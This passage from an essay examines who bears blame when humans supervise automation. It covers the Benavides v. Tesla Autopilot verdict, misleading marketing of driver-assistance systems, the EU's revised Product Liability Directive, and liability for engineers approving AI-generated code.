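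One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident.

Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when the correct response was to lower it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

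Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer faced the lawsuits, and the press blamed the computer. A few well-known accidents can't show how often operators are blamed.

The pattern can extend to criminal law. In 2018 an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Volvo's automatic braking was off whenever that software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had some control, since the job was to watch the road, but Uber had removed a safeguard that might have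 prevented the death.

### Does responsibility keep people attentive?

Defenders of the basic rule reply that drivers who could blame the car would watch the road less. This is plausible, but even for ordinary driving, the evidence is mixed on whether drivers take less care when they are less liable. Some American states have no-fault insurance, which limits injured people's right to sue the driver who hit them. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) linked no-fault insurance to more fatal crashes, while a RAND study by Loughran in the same year found no such effect.

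Responsibility seems to help even less when a machine does most of the task. It made little difference to the pilots in Mosier's simulator, and many drivers in the Level 2 field trials grew more distracted even though they were fully responsible by law. The threat of blame may deter a deliberate risk, such as sleeping at the wheel, but it can't do much to prevent a lapse of attention that the driver doesn't notice.

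If the driver is always fully liable, a carmaker has less reason to prevent misuse it can foresee.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The leading case began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h) while the car kept steering. He then dropped a phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

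McGee told the police, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign". McGee also admitted knowing that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and having had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers that distance in 11 seconds. A driver with the average Level 2 take-over time would have needed about 107 metres to react and stop.

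The case against Tesla rested on what the company could have done before and during those 11 seconds. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 metres away.

Tesla also let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, although its manual said the steering function was only for motorways and similar roads. General Motors already restricted its system to suitable roads. In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which disabled Autopilot because he was inattentive. One of them was on that drive. Each time, he could restore the system by putting the car in park and then back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts said Tesla should have locked drivers out for a week after three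 strikeouts.

Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that McGee alone had caused the crash, by speeding with a foot on the accelerator while feeling around for a phone. It said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. That is a good answer to the complaint about braking, but a weaker one to the complaint about strikeouts, because Tesla's software already counted them and a longer lock-out needed no new sensor. Still, the plaintiffs' experts conceded that they could not rule out that McGee would have reached for the phone in a car without Autopilot.

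In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which is more than four fifths of the total. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in compensation. McGee had settled separately, and Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

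Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). In November, Tesla was still asking the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court to overturn it (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Outside groups disagree about how the verdict will affect the industry. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce say it could stifle innovation (Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have money at stake, and one verdict, still under appeal, isn't enough evidence to tell which is right.

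Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In another case, a driver named Huang died after hitting a concrete barrier while playing a game on a phone, and Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum just before trial. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise anything, which may have made the jury in their case more willing to consider Tesla's responsibility as well as the driver's.

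### What a product's name promises

Florida courts can treat a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A product's name and advertising help create those expectations. NHTSA concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

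It is harder to show that a name caused a particular crash. Tesla stated in one video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but the court had no evidence that McGee had seen it. McGee knew that the car was not self-driving but still expected it to stop for a parked vehicle. People can understand a system's general limits and still overestimate what it will do in a specific situation.

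A regulator can act without proving that an advertisement caused a crash. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California DMV, which licenses car makers and dealers, ruled that "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. It also cited Tesla's statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

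Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in California, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never showed that anyone was misled and that Tesla tells buyers several times that the cars are not autonomous, according to Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026).

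Buyers who sue as a group have a harder task. In October 2026 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ended a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The buyers may still sue individually.

China restricted such language across the industry. In April 2025, weeks after the Xiaomi crash in Anhui, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do. According to press reports of the meeting, they could no longer advertise "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" and had to call the systems "combined driver assistance". UNECE leaves the choice of words to national authorities, but says carmakers should not market a Level 2 system with terms those authorities have found misleading.

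### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. As before, an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The main changes for connected products are these:

- Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside an oven or by download. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially does not.
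- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, while the product remains under its control.
- If the claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect or its link to the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

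Suppose a manufacturer sells the oven with the faulty timer in 2027, and the update that removes its four-hour limit causes a fire. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the oven was safe when it left the factory. The manufacturer may also have to hand over its records of the update and of every command the oven received.

The manufacturer will probably point out that the cook pressed the enabling button and tapped "start". How much this helps the manufacturer depends on who is claiming compensation. If the cook claims and was partly at fault, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it. But if the fire injures a neighbour, the cook's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective oven owes the neighbour. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of that money from the cook.

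A message such as "I accept responsibility for remote use" would not change this, because manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. A warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A confirmation step helps the manufacturer more if it prevents accidents, since courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. If most people can be expected to tap "confirm" without looking, the step is weak evidence that the oven was safe.

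### Code that an engineer approved

The Directive makes companies liable, so a person injured by the oven would normally claim against its manufacturer, not the engineer who approved the timer change. Employers also generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work. The engineer is more likely to face discipline or a damaged reputation than a claim.

Contracts usually place responsibility on whoever uses the coding tool. GitHub's terms for its AI assistant, Copilot, leave customers responsible for their code, including any suggestions they accept. Open-source projects have similar policies. The Linux kernel's guidelines forbid AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A person must review all the machine-written code, take full responsibility for it and add the line themselves.

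No court seems to have published a ruling on whether an engineer is personally liable for approving harmful machine-written code. The closest decisions concern other kinds of work. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted, and then defended, court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. Both rulings made the people or company using the AI answerable for its output. But the lawyers could have checked in minutes whether the decisions existed, whereas checking a code change may require knowledge that the reviewer doesn't have.

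### Could the person have known, had time and had the means to act?

It is fair to blame someone for the final action if they could have known about the danger, had time to respond and had the means to prevent the harm. These conditions are judged as if the person had been doing what their role reasonably required. Otherwise a driver could escape blame by falling asleep.

| Person | Could they have known? | Did they have time? | Did they have the means? |
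|---|---|---|---|
| McGee, approaching the junction | Yes, by looking up | Yes, about 11 seconds | Yes, the brake |
| A driver whose car pulls away at a red light without warning | Only once it moves | Perhaps not | Yes, the brake |
| A cook who left a tray in the oven | Yes | Yes | Yes, by removing it |
| A cook whose flatmate added the tray later | No, unless somebody told them | Yes | Yes, by not starting the oven |
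| A reviewer with three minutes and no list of hazards | Probably not | No | Yes, by rejecting the change |
| A reviewer with 20 minutes and the list | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rejecting the change |

McGee meets all three conditions and so does not fit Elish's description of a person with little control. That does not clear Tesla, which knew about the repeated inattention and could have restricted the system long before the crash.

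Everyone in the table has the means to prevent the harm, because designers always provide a brake or a button for refusing. They differ in knowledge and time, which depend heavily on the companies that design the product or organise the work. The oven manufacturer could cancel remote operation when the flatmate opens the door, and the reviewer's employer could supply the list of hazards and allow 20 minutes to read the change. If a company provides neither knowledge nor time, it should bear most of the blame for what the person approves.
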